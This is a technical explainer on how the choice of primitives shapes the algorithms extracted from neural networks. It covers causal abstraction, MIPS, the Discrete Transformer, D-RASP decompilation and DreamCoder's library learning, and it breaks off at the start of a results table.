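# Learned and language-model-written primitives for extracting algorithms from neural networks

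## What are primitives, and why does their choice matter when extracting an algorithm from a network?

A neural network is a function whose numerical settings come from training instead of from a programmer. It passes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. For an input x, the first layer computes h₁ = f₀(x), the next computes h₂ = f₁(h₁), and so on until the last layer produces the output. Researchers can read all of the intermediate numbers, called activations, and overwrite any of them during a run. But the activations are unlabeled, and a large network has too many for anyone to inspect one by one.

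Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these values stand for. The field's premise is that training finds parameters that implement an algorithm, and that different parts of the network learn different steps of it (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Mechanism extraction is the attempt to write that algorithm as a program that describes how the network computes its output as well as what it outputs. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) point out in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* that English descriptions can be ambiguous, whereas a researcher can run a program in place of the component it describes and measure whether the network still works.

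A primitive is an operation that a program can use without defining it, such as addition or "fetch the previous token" (a token is a word or a piece of one). The starting set of primitives and the rules for combining them form the base language, also called a domain-specific language (DSL). A programmer can combine existing primitives into a new named function, called an abstraction, and then use it as if it were a primitive. The library consists of the base language and its abstractions.

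Someone has to pick the primitives before a search for programs can start. Méloux, Portet and colleagues noted in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that the field had no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test against a network, and that earlier researchers had proposed a few by hand. The primitives narrow that choice further, because the search will not find an algorithm that they cannot express, or can express only at great length.

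### Program synthesis and the program prior

Program synthesis is automated search for a program that meets a specification. In the simplest setting, the specification is a list of input-output pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the search succeeds when it finds a program π such that π(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every pair. In mechanism extraction, the pairs can come from the network itself, in which case yᵢ is the network's output on xᵢ, even if that output is incorrect.

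Many programs will satisfy any such list. A lookup table that simply stores the pairs satisfies it perfectly and explains nothing. Synthesis systems therefore rank the programs that fit, usually by length. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, write the ranking as a search for the program that maximises

log p(task | π) + log p(π | L),

where L is the library. The term log p(task | π) checks the program against the pairs: it is zero if the program gets them all right and minus infinity if it does not. The term log p(π | L) is the program prior, i.e., how probable the program is before anyone looks at the data. It comes from multiplying together the probabilities of the pieces that make up the program, so each further piece lowers it, and long programs are improbable ones.

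In the simplest case, the library has V equally probable symbols. A program of n symbols then has prior probability V⁻ⁿ, and its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down, is n × log₂V. Adding symbols to the library usually reduces n, because one symbol can replace several, but it always increases log₂V, the number of bits needed for each symbol.

### When a program describes a mechanism

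Matching a network's outputs is not enough to identify its algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z. One program adds x and y, stores the result, and then adds z. Another adds y and z first. Both have perfect match accuracy (the share of inputs on which program and network give the same answer), so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them. They differ in their intermediate value, which is x + y in the first program and y + z in the second. A mechanistic explanation therefore includes both an algorithm and the places in the network that hold the algorithm's intermediate values, which Méloux and colleagues call the "what" and the "where".

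Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that, roughly, a system implements a computation if the two agree on what would happen under interventions as well as in normal running. So if a network implements a program, forcing an intermediate value in the program should change the program's answer in the same way that forcing the matching value in the network changes the network's answer.

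The standard test of this is the interchange intervention, which takes an internal value from a run on one input, puts it into a run on another input, and compares the outputs of the network and the program. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. The program computes s = x + y and then s + z, so it returns 6 on the input (1, 2, 3). On (4, 5, 6), s is 9. Putting that 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3) makes the program return 9 + 3 = 12. To test the network, we guess which location holds x + y, record the activations there while the network processes (4, 5, 6), and paste them into the same location while it processes (1, 2, 3). If the network also outputs 12, the guess has passed the test for this pair of inputs.

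One trial is weak evidence, and this one can't distinguish between three possible programs. The program that starts with y + z predicts 1 + 11 = 12 for the same swap, and the program that starts with x + z also predicts 10 + 2 = 12. The donor input (2, 5, 9) is better because the programs that start with x + y, y + z and x + z then predict 10, 15 and 13, respectively. Researchers therefore run the test on many pairs of inputs and report the share on which the network and program agree, called interchange intervention accuracy.

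Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, carried out this test on GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model. They trained it until it added three numbers between 1 and 10 without error, then compared programs with different intermediate values at each layer. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate. By layer 11, only the complete sum was left. In between, the program that starts with x + y did better than those that start with another pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y. But none of the partial-sum programs was fully accurate in those layers. The only program that was accurate at every layer adds all three numbers in a single step, so we learn almost nothing from it about how the model computes the sum. The researchers had written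 the candidate programs themselves, and their list did not include a good one for the middle layers.

Even a perfect score is limited evidence. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network fits any algorithm if researchers may match activations to program values in any way they like.

### One behaviour in three vocabularies

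The exclusive-or (xor) of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a network computes xor without error, and we search for the shortest program with the same behaviour. The table shows the result for three vocabularies, counting each symbol as log₂V bits, where V is the number of symbols in the vocabulary. Brackets are not counted, because a notation that places each operation after its arguments (a b + 2 %) does not need them. Here % means "remainder after division by".

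| Vocabulary | Shortest program | Symbols | Bits per symbol | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, %, 2, a, b | (a + b) % 2 | 5 | 2.32 | 11.6 |
| and, or, not, a, b | (a or b) and not (a and b) | 8 | 2.32 | 18.6 |
| and, or, not, xor, a, b | a xor b | 3 | 2.58 | 7.8 |

These figures come from arithmetic, not from measurements of any system. Every row covers the same network with the same behaviour, but the programs describe its internals differently. The arithmetic program has one internal value, a sum that can be 0, 1 or 2. The Boolean program has two internal bits, "at least one" and "both". The program a xor b has nothing between input and output.

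The difference also affects which tests a researcher would try. Under the Boolean program, replacing the "both" bit in the run on (1, 1) with its value from (0, 0) should flip the answer from 0 to 1. The arithmetic program has no "both" bit, so a researcher who started from arithmetic primitives would have no reason to try the swap.

Even if we pool the arithmetic and Boolean vocabularies, the search returns the arithmetic program whatever the network is doing internally. The pooled set has eight symbols at 3 bits each, so the arithmetic program takes 15 bits and the Boolean one 24. The arithmetic program's prior is therefore 2⁹ = 512 times higher.

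Even a single vocabulary can allow many programs for the same function. Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on xor and counted 56 different formulas for it that use only "and", "or" and negation, with at most three levels of nesting. Choosing the shortest singles out one such formula, but the margin can be very small. For example, (a and not b) or (not a and b) takes 9 symbols, one more than the Boolean program in the table.

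Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a related freedom in how the network's variables are defined. One of their circuits takes four bits and checks whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two results match. Another also checks the first pair but computes the final answer directly from all four bits. A suitable redefinition of the internal variables turns the second circuit into the first, but a simple change to one variable in the first circuit then corresponds to replacing several functions at once in the second. Whether to allow such redefinitions depends on which operations on the system one is willing to treat as basic.

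Published programs also show the effect of vocabulary. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built MIPS, a system that converts small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) into Python programs. For a network trained on the xor of two bit strings, MIPS printed b ^ c, where ^ is Python's sign for xor. Another network kept a running bit a and flipped it whenever the incoming bits b and c were both 1. A programmer would write that as a ^ (b and c), which has 5 symbols, but MIPS printed four clauses of "and" and "not" joined by "or", which have 28.

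Both programs are correct, but they differ because of the forms MIPS considers for functions of bits. It can always list the input combinations that give 1. It can also write a formula in the number of 1s among the inputs, but only if the function doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. The flipping rule, unlike plain xor, does depend on the order, so MIPS wrote the second program as a list of cases, and a reader has to work out the xor from them.

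### How a fixed set of primitives fails

According to Grand and colleagues, a designer who chooses a fixed set of primitives can make a complex task unsolvable by omitting a key primitive, or make the search intractable by including unnecessary ones.

Leaving out a primitive may only make the right program longer, as with the 28 symbols above, but programs soon become too long for a search to find. For nonlinear functions of whole numbers, MIPS tries every formula of up to 6 symbols. A formula that depends on four quantities needs at least 7, four for the quantities and three for the operations that join them, so the search can never find one. In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) describe a system that learned to sort lists of numbers with a program of five function calls, which it found in under ten minutes using functions it had defined earlier. Written in the primitives the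 system started with, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis, Wong and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

Some sets of primitives cannot express a given function, however long the program. For example, "and" and "or" cannot express xor without "not". Changing an input from 0 to 1 sometimes changes xor's output from 1 to 0, which cannot happen in a formula built only from "and" and "or".

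In mechanism extraction, omitting a primitive carries a further danger that ordinary program synthesis does not face, because the search may succeed and still return the wrong mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small network that learned modular addition, i.e., addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. People might do this with simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treats numbers as angles and combines their sines and cosines. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. With + and % in the vocabulary, the short expression (a + b) % p would match every answer, but without sines and cosines the vocabulary could hardly describe what the network was doing.

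Including every primitive that might be useful makes the search larger. Ellis and colleagues put its difficulty at roughly breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step. A good primitive adds to the breadth but can reduce the depth by much more. For xor, the five Boolean symbols allow 5⁸ = 390,625 strings of the necessary length, but adding xor itself to the vocabulary reduces this to 6³ = 216. A useless primitive only adds breadth. There are 3,125 five-symbol strings over a vocabulary of five symbols, and more than 300 million over a vocabulary of fifty. Choosing well requires knowing in advance which operations the algorithm will need, but in mechanism extraction the algorithm is not yet known.

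Researchers have two ways to avoid fixing the vocabulary by hand. One is to learn it. Library learning starts from a small base language and a collection of tasks or programs. It looks for definitions that would shorten many programs at once and adds them as abstractions, using a score that penalizes the length of both the library and the programs. The third row of the table shows the gain if xor is among the definitions it finds. A learned abstraction can always be unfolded, or replaced by its definition until only base primitives remain. It therefore makes programs shorter and easier to find, but cannot express anything that the base language could not. DreamCoder learned its abstractions from tasks such as list processing, drawing and physical laws, not from the internals of networks.

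The other way is to use an open vocabulary, a general programming language such as Python, and have a language model write the candidate programs. Hayes and colleagues did this for attention heads, the components of a language model that determine how much each token draws on the others. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of a head's behaviour, asked it for Python functions that would reproduce it, and let it call standard packages for numerical and linguistic processing. Nobody has to list the primitives or set a penalty for each symbol. The language model's training presumably takes over that role, since it makes some functions likely candidates and others very unlikely.

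## How far do current extraction methods rely on primitives chosen by researchers?

Between 2024 and 2026, three research groups built systems that automatically turn trained networks into programs. All three groups wrote the primitives themselves. The systems differ in how much of a network the primitives have to cover and in what happens when no primitive fits.

### MIPS

MIPS trains a new network for each task. Michaud and colleagues used recurrent networks, in which a list of numbers called the hidden state carries information from one input item to the next. If h is the hidden state, x the input and y the output, then hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ). A fixed Python template supplies the loop over the input, so MIPS only has to find formulas for f and g.

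MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. Five numbers set the network's size: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and of g. MIPS trains larger and larger networks until one gets every test answer right, then searches for a smaller one that also does. On tasks where the correct output is the item k steps back, the smallest network had a hidden state of k + 1 numbers, just enough to store the current item and the k items before it.

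Even a minimal network usually has weights that look random. If f stretches or rotates the hidden state and g undoes the change, the outputs stay the same, so training can produce any of countless equivalent networks. MIPS uses this freedom to apply five fixed transformations that turn weights into zeros and other whole numbers where possible. Without them, a network that adds the last five inputs yields a program with five entangled update rules and constants such as 472 and 480. With them, each variable passes its value to the next, and the output is the sum of all five.

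MIPS then turns the hidden states into bits or integers. Suppose the hidden state is a single number with the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values equal 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and MIPS treats them as the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. It does the same for grids in several dimensions. If the states instead form 2ᵇ tight clusters, MIPS treats them as b bits. It can't directly determine which bits each cluster stands for, so it tries all (2ᵇ)! labelings (24 for two bits, 40,320 for three) and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Program length therefore helps determine what the variables mean, as well as which formula connects them.

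At this point f and g are lookup tables, and MIPS searches for formulas that reproduce them. For functions of bits, it has the two forms described earlier, a list of cases and a formula in the number of 1s. For linear functions of integers, it fits the coefficients and rounds them. For everything else, it tries combinations of ten operations that Michaud and colleagues supplied:

- six that take one number: add 1, subtract 1, change the sign, take the absolute value, test for zero, and an operation labeled H, presumably the step function that separates negative numbers from the rest
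- four that take two numbers: +, −, × and %

If no formula fits within the computing budget, MIPS returns the formula "a", which is the first variable. The resulting program runs but gives wrong answers.

MIPS solved 32 of the benchmark's 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo (the January 2024 version) solved 30 when it had to guess the rule from example lists. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS did not. Language models have since improved so much that the comparison is only of historical interest. One of the 13 tasks that only MIPS solved was binary addition. The network's hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS decoded as an output bit and a carry bit. The resulting program was the standard method of adding column by column and carrying, and the researchers then proved it correct for all binary numbers.

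Michaud and colleagues had already removed every task that their networks failed to learn, so all 30 failures occurred in extraction. They describe two main causes, and a longer list of operations would not have helped with either. Sometimes noise puts a few wrong integers into the lookup table. A person can still recognize the formula behind such a table, as with |current| − |previous|, but MIPS requires an exact fit and finds no formula. In other cases, such as finding the most common digit so far, the network stores information in continuous values rather than bits or integers.

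### The Discrete Transformer

Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers called the residual stream at each position in the text. Attention heads move information between positions, and small feed-forward networks called MLPs compute new values at each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, so the same numbers come to hold many overlapping quantities.

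Three earlier projects connected transformers with programs. RASP (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) is a programming language whose primitives imitate transformer operations by selecting positions, aggregating the values found there, and computing at a single position. Tracr (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Transformer Programs (Friedman and colleagues, 2023) are transformers constrained tightly enough that they can be converted directly into code after training.

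Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built on that last approach in *Weights to Code*. The residual stream of their Discrete Transformer is a list of separate numbers, and each component appends its result to the list instead of adding it to existing values. An attention head copies one number from one position. An arithmetic unit, which is a very small MLP, takes two numbers from the list and returns one. The output is a weighted sum of the list. Early in training, each component reads a blend of the available numbers. Training gradually sharpens these blends until each component reads from specific places.

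To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues test every attention head for two behaviors: "fixed offset", where the head always copies from the same distance back (e.g., the previous position), and "windowed extremum", where it copies the largest or smallest of the last few values. For the arithmetic units, they use PySR, a symbolic regression tool that evolves formulas until one fits the recorded inputs and outputs. Its default operators include +, −, × and ÷, and the researchers added others, such as max(0, x), for nonlinear tasks. They then work backwards from the output, replacing each variable with a formula or a copying rule until only the input remains.

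The extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. The errors on the other four probably come from the networks rather than the extraction, because training error was far higher on those tasks. The clearest gain over MIPS is on five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average, which MIPS cannot handle. The typical error on these was below 0.01.

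However, the researchers took most of the tasks from the MIPS benchmark and left out those whose rules PySR's default operators cannot express, such as recognizing palindromes. These results therefore don't show how often a missing operator would make the method fail on an arbitrary network.

The choice of operators also affects the programs that do work. For the xor of the last two bits, the extracted code simplifies to x + y − 2xy, a further program for the function we met in three vocabularies above. For a running total modulo 3, the published code contains no remainder operation. Let s be the previous total plus the new input. Rounded and rearranged, the code computes about

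0.155s + 0.90 − 0.66/(s + 0.59) − 0.56/(s − 2.53).

For s = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, this gives the right answers, 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1, to within 0.02. The wrap-around comes from the last term, whose sign flips between s = 2 and s = 3. At s = 5, which never occurs if the inputs are 0, 1 or 2, the formula gives about 1.3 instead of 2.

Zhang and colleagues write that PySR reliably converges to exact expressions in this setting, but this formula is a curve through a handful of points. It also contains two divisions, while the arithmetic unit it describes uses only weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function. As in the earlier example of modular addition, the formula gives the same answers as the network but uses different operations.

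Some attention heads match neither hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues examined these "unmatched heads" and concluded that they are noise or duplicates. In the network for bitwise "and", for example, one head had a disordered pattern, but no later component used its output. That is a good reason to ignore a head, even if researchers don't recognize what it does.

The two hypotheses were not enough for every task. When the researchers added tasks for retrieving a value by its key and computing a running mean, they also added a new type of head for each, one that selects by equality and one that averages. Both extractions then succeeded with very small errors. The researchers knew what to add because they knew what the tasks required. In an unfamiliar network, an unmatched head whose output later components use would suggest that some primitive is missing, but not which one.

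The architecture also limits which algorithms a network can learn. A small network whose arithmetic units took two inputs failed to compute the xor of the last three bits, but succeeded when the units could take three. When Zhang and colleagues removed the arithmetic units from a network that finds the larger of two numbers, it learned to use windowed-maximum heads instead of the formula y + max(0, x − y). They present this as a way to steer which algorithm a network learns. The extracted algorithm therefore partly reflects the network's design, and an ordinary transformer trained on the same data might compute the answer differently.

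The form of the programs also depends on the training setup. Input and output sequences both had length 10, and the program for a running total fetches each new input from nine positions back, which is correct only for sequences of that length.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, started from ordinary transformers in the style of GPT-2. The networks were small, with at most four layers, and each learned a single task by standard training. The target language is a version of RASP called D-RASP, which has four operations:

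- *select* gives a score to each pair of positions
- *aggregate* uses the scores to average values from the current and earlier positions
- *element-wise operation* applies a function at each position separately
- *project* converts a variable into scores for the possible next tokens

Together, select and aggregate describe an attention head. If q(i) is a variable at the current position i and k(j) is a variable at an earlier position j, the score is q(i)ᵀ A k(j), where A is a table of numbers. For example, if q and k both encode tokens and A has large numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the score is high exactly when the two tokens are the same. A D-RASP program may use any table for A and any function as an element-wise operation, so it can be unreadable.

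Huang and colleagues prove that a D-RASP program can reproduce a transformer's outputs exactly if layer normalization divides by a constant. The program has a separate variable for each path that information can take through the network. Normally, each layer normalization step divides the residual stream by its own standard deviation, so changing one quantity in the stream changes the divisor for all of them. Huang and colleagues replace this varying divisor with a constant and check whether the network still makes nearly the same predictions.

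The number of paths grows quickly. Every network starts with two variables, the token and its position. In a network with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, because the heads add four new versions of every variable and the MLP then doubles the total. After three layers there are 2,000 variables. Each head in the fourth layer needs a select operation for every pair of variables, which adds 4 × 2,000² = 16 million lines. The full program for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string has 16,201,616 lines.

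Huang and colleagues prune the network without ever writing this program out. They attach a gate to each connection, and a closed gate replaces the signal with a constant. Training then closes as many gates as it can while keeping the predictions close to those of the original network. They first prune connections between whole components, then individual paths, and finally individual select operations. For the task of finding the most frequent character, the remaining program has three lines. It averages the tokens seen so far to get each character's share, uses these shares as scores, and predicts the character with the highest score. A one-layer network, whose full translation has 56 lines, yields the same program.

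The researchers count a decompilation as successful if match accuracy is at least 90%. They use a strict version of match accuracy, in which an input counts as a match only if the program and the network agree at every position where the network had to make a prediction.

By this standard, pruning succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a network trained on inputs of length up to 50 generalized to lengths up to 150. It failed on copying strings with repeats, parity and binary addition, the three tasks where no network generalized. The researchers also trained networks to recognize formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. Decompilation succeeded on 9 of the 14 languages on which a network generalized.

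Huang and colleagues argue that networks that do not generalize probably have no short program to find, so failing to decompile them is a finding about the networks. That may be right for many of them, but it does not explain the failures on the other five formal languages. The networks trained on those languages scored 100% at every length tested, and decompilation failed because they did not tolerate a constant divisor. The link between generalization and decompilation is also weaker when the researchers train the same architecture with ten different random seeds. For copying strings in which no pair of neighboring tokens repeats, all ten networks generalized but only seven could be decompiled. For three interleaved majority votes, none of the ten generalized, yet two could be decompiled.

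### The hand-written list

Pruning shortens a program but leaves it full of numerical tables and small neural networks. To make these readable, Huang and colleagues try to replace each with a primitive from a list of 14.

| Replaces | Primitive | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with one input | No-op | returns the input unchanged |
| | Sharpen | raises each entry to the power 2, 3 or 5 and rescales |
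| | Harden | puts 1 at the largest entry and 0 elsewhere |
| | 0–1 balance | compares the amounts of 0s and 1s |
| | Is-pure | marks an entry that exceeds a threshold |
| MLP with several inputs | Keep one | returns one input and ignores the others |
| | Cartesian product | makes an entry for every combination of values |
| Table of numbers | Diagonal | matches equal values |
| | k-th diagonal | matches values that differ by k |
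| | Every k-th | matches multiples of k |
| | Marker | picks out the start, separator or end marker |
| | Increasing | gives steadily rising weights |
| | Decreasing | gives steadily falling weights |
| | Zeros | treats all entries alike |

Some of these primitives are very general, but others suggest the researchers had particular tasks in mind. For instance, the method tries "0–1 balance" only when 0 and 1 are the only ordinary tokens.

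An MLP primitive has to keep match accuracy at 90% or more, and a table primitive has to keep it at 95% or more of its value after pruning. The losses allowed by these thresholds can add up. In one program for interleaved majority votes, match accuracy fell from 92% to 80% once the primitives were in place, and in one program for counting it fell from 94% to 86%. Both readable versions are below the 90% that the researchers require of the pruned program. Other networks trained on the same two tasks gave programs that stayed above 90%. Across all the tasks, average match accuracy was 95% both before and after this step.

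When no primitive fits a table, the method pushes the table's entries towards zero and whole numbers and leaves the result in the program. When no primitive fits an MLP, the method keeps the original MLP and shows sample inputs alongside the tokens or attention scores they promote. It then cannot match primitives to any later MLP on the same path, because the values reaching that MLP no longer have labels. A person has to interpret what remains and may then add a new primitive.

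Primitives replaced a minority of the operations in the published programs: 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of MLP operations.

Two of the programs show the difference this makes. One copies a list of numbers without repeats, and every operation in it matched a primitive:

1. Select the position just before each position (k-th diagonal, with k = 1).
2. Store the token found there, so that every position also records its predecessor.
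3. Select the position whose predecessor equals the current token (diagonal).
4. Fetch the token at that position.
5. Use it as the prediction (diagonal), with a small bias towards the end marker in case nothing was found.

Suppose the input is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has already written 14 and 23. The current token is 23, and the only token that follows a 23 is 6, so the program predicts 6. Special rules for the separator make the program start with 14. The program matched the network on 94% of inputs. Researchers already knew this mechanism, called an induction head, from language models and had predicted that transformers would use it for this task.

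The other program sorts a list of numbers, and no primitive fitted its table or its MLP. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, it should output 4, 9, 10, 15. The select operation uses a large learned table whose scores are highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one and decrease as the numbers get larger. From 4, the program therefore fetches mostly 9, with smaller amounts of 10 and 15, and the MLP turns this blend into 9. When the current number is 15, the list has no larger number, so the scores are nearly even, and the MLP turns that blend into the end marker. This program matched the network on 90% of inputs.

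Huang and colleagues worked this out from heat maps of the table and of the MLP's response to sample inputs. The list did not help because no table in it means "the smallest number larger than this one". The k-th diagonal requires a fixed difference, and the increasing and decreasing tables ignore the current number. "Harden" comes close to describing the MLP, but it probably failed because it would not turn an even blend into the end marker.

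The sorting program's match accuracy was measured using the table and the MLP. Replacing them with the verbal description, "find the smallest larger number", would produce a new program that needs its own test. For the copying program, by contrast, the researchers ran and tested the readable operations directly.

### What each system takes for granted

| | MIPS | Discrete Transformer | D-RASP decompilation |
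|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | smallest recurrent network that solves the task | special transformer with copying heads and two-input arithmetic units | ordinary small transformer that tolerates a constant divisor |
| Internal values | bits or integers | single numbers | mostly lists indexed by token or position |
| Supplied operations | two forms for bits, linear formulas, ten integer operations | two head patterns, PySR's operators and additions such as max(0, x) | 14 primitives |
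| Form of the program | loop that updates a fixed set of variables | formulas over a sequence of fixed length | select, aggregate, element-wise and project steps for any length up to a maximum |
| If nothing fits | returns a wrong formula | ignores the head if its output is unused; otherwise needs a new hypothesis | keeps the table or MLP for a person to read |

The supplied operations are the easiest of these assumptions to change. Zhang and colleagues added two types of head without altering the rest of their method, and adding an entry to the D-RASP list would not change the translation or pruning. Using an open vocabulary, like the Python functions that Hayes and colleagues used for attention heads, also mainly changes the operations row of the table.

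Many of the reported failures happened before the choice of primitives mattered, so better primitives would not have prevented them. MIPS failed when hidden states were noisy or continuous, and D-RASP decompilation failed on five formal languages because of layer normalization. Better primitives would, however, have made the sorting program easier to read.

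## How does DreamCoder learn new primitives from the programs it has solved?

DreamCoder extends its own list of operations, whereas the extraction systems of 2024 to 2026 all search with operations that researchers listed in advance. DreamCoder starts with a base language and a set of tasks, writes programs that solve some of the tasks, and adds parts that recur in those programs to its library as abstractions. The larger library lets it solve more tasks, and it can then find further abstractions in the new programs. Ellis and colleagues published their main evaluation of the system in 2021.

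### The objective

The program search described earlier treats the library L as fixed, but in library learning L can change. Grand and colleagues write the goal as choosing a library L, and a program πₜ for each task t, that together maximize

Σₜ [log p(t | πₜ) + log p(πₜ | L)] + log p(L | L₀),

where L₀ is the base language. The square brackets contain the earlier score for a single program, which rewards short programs that solve the task. The last term, log p(L | L₀), penalizes the library for the length of the definitions it adds to the base language. Without it, the best library could simply store the whole solution to every task as a symbol of its own.

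Ellis and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting 1 from every number. The base language in this example has no "map", the standard function that applies an operation to each item of a list, so each program has to include the recursion itself. If the list is empty, the program returns an empty list. Otherwise, it changes the first item and puts it in front of the result for the rest of the list. The table counts the symbols in each program, excluding brackets and the markers that introduce variables.

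| | Without map | With map |
|---|---|---|
| Double every number | 14 | 4 |
| Subtract 1 from every number | 13 | 4 |
| Definition of map | – | 12 |
| Total | 27 | 20 |

Adding map saves 7 symbols. If doubling were the only task, adding map would instead take 2 more symbols (16 against 14). Whether a function enters the library therefore depends on the other tasks in the collection.

In DreamCoder's actual score, each function in the library has its own probability, so common functions take fewer bits than rare ones. A setting, λ, determines the penalty for each symbol in a definition, and every new function adds a small fixed penalty.

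DreamCoder cannot maximize this score directly because there are infinitely many programs. It keeps up to five programs for each task and alternates between improving the programs and improving the library. Each cycle has a wake phase, in which DreamCoder looks for programs, and two sleep phases, called abstraction and dreaming. The terms "wake" and "sleep" come from the wake-sleep algorithm, an older method for training neural networks.

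### Wake: searching for programs

In the wake phase, DreamCoder usually takes a random batch of tasks and tries to solve each one with the current library. It generates programs from most to least probable and runs each one on the task's examples until time runs out.

A neural network called the recognition model sets the order by using the examples to predict which functions the solution is likely to contain. One task, for instance, turns [7 2 3] into [4 3 8] by adding 1 to each number and reversing the list. For this task, a well-trained recognition model would give addition and the number 1 a higher probability than a test for prime numbers.

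The recognition model runs only once per task, producing a table of the probability that function i appears as the k-th argument of function j. The search looks up these probabilities as it builds programs. The table can rule out adding 0 or dividing by 1 while still allowing programs that divide 1 by something else. A growing library gives the search more choices at each step, and the recognition model compensates by assigning most of them a low probability.

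### Abstraction: rewriting programs to find shared parts

The doubling and subtracting programs differ in the middle, where one has first(l) + first(l) and the other has first(l) − 1. A system that looked only for identical pieces of code would not find map, because map leaves that part of the code to be filled in.

DreamCoder finds the gap by running function calls backwards. A computer evaluates a call by putting the argument into the function's definition, so if f(x) = x + x, then f(5) becomes 5 + 5. In reverse, 5 + 5 could have come from x + x, x + 5 or 5 + x with x = 5, or from a function that ignores its argument. DreamCoder considers such reverse steps throughout each program, up to three in a row.

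In the doubling program, one reverse step turns first(l) + first(l) into g(first(l)), where g(z) = z + z. In the subtracting program, first(l) − 1 also becomes g(first(l)), but with g(z) = z − 1. The programs now differ only in g, so making g an argument gives map.

Each of these short programs has about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings, which would take centuries to list. DreamCoder instead stores them in a graph of about a million nodes, which it can build in minutes. The graph saves space in two ways:

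- **Choices.** A single entry such as [x or 5] + [x or 5] represents four expressions. Twenty independent choices of this kind would represent more than a million.
- **Equivalences.** Suppose a program contains (1 + 1) × (5 + 5). One reverse step shows that 1 + 1 equals double(1), and another that 5 + 5 equals double(5). Because the graph records both facts, it also contains double(1) × double(5), although reaching that expression directly would take two steps.

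DreamCoder then tests candidate abstractions. For each one, it finds the shortest version of every program in the graph, counting the candidate as a single symbol, and calculates the new score. It adds the best candidate and repeats until no addition improves the score. This is slow, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of reverse steps. Grand and colleagues report that Stitch, a later system, compresses programs 1,000 to 10,000 times faster.

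Every rewritten program expands back into exactly the program it came from, so shortening a correct description of a network's mechanism cannot make it wrong. But DreamCoder finds only equivalences that come from defining and calling functions, not those that depend on the laws of arithmetic or logic. For example, it could not detect that the two Boolean formulas for xor from earlier, `(a or b) and not (a and b)` and `(a and not b) or (not a and b)`, compute the same function and that one abstraction could replace both.

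### Dreaming: training the recognition model

DreamCoder typically has 100 to 200 training tasks, too few to train a large recognition model, so it makes more. It assembles random programs from the current library, runs them on inputs from the real tasks, and treats the results as new tasks. These "fantasies" make up half of the training data, and the other half is "replays", which are real tasks that DreamCoder has already solved.

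DreamCoder's random programs, called fantasies, improve as its library does. In the drawing domain, most of the early fantasies draw a single line. After twenty cycles, they combine learned shapes into patterns that do not appear in the training tasks.

For each fantasy, the recognition model learns to predict the most probable program with the right behavior, which may not be the random program that produced the task. This makes the search less likely to try many versions of the same function. Ellis and colleagues tested this on sums of 0s and 1s. When they trained the model to predict the most probable program, 97.9% of the sums it generated grouped their terms to the right, as in 1 + (1 + 1), and only 2.5% added a zero. When they trained it to match the whole range of programs that fit a task, the figures were 55.8% and 31.9%. The direction of grouping is arbitrary, and with other random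 starting values the model learned to group to the left.

### From filter to sort

The list-processing domain shows how abstractions build on one another. An earlier version of the paper, from 2020, describes 218 tasks with 15 examples each, of which Ellis and colleagues used half for training. DreamCoder added about 20 functions to its library, including this chain:

1. *Filter* keeps the items of a list that pass a test.
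2. *Maximum*, which uses filter, returns the largest item.
3. *Nth largest* uses both filter and maximum. One can find the second-largest item, for example, by filtering out the largest and taking the maximum of the rest.
4. The sorting program fetches the nth largest item for each n in turn.

DreamCoder found the sorting program after six cycles. The program's five function calls become 32 when unfolded, because unfolding replaces every use of an abstraction with its definition.

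People chose the names in this chain. DreamCoder doesn't name its abstractions, and a convenient label can hide details of the code. *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction* (Ellis, Morales and colleagues, 2018) lists some of the functions learned by EC2, DreamCoder's predecessor. It describes one as the maximum of a list, but that function starts with 0 as the maximum and updates it whenever it meets a larger number, so it returns 0 if every number in the list is negative.

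### Results in eight domains

Ellis and colleagues applied DreamCoder to eight domains, each with its own base language.

| Domain | Tasks | Starting primitives | Examples of what DreamCoder learned |
|---|---|---|---|
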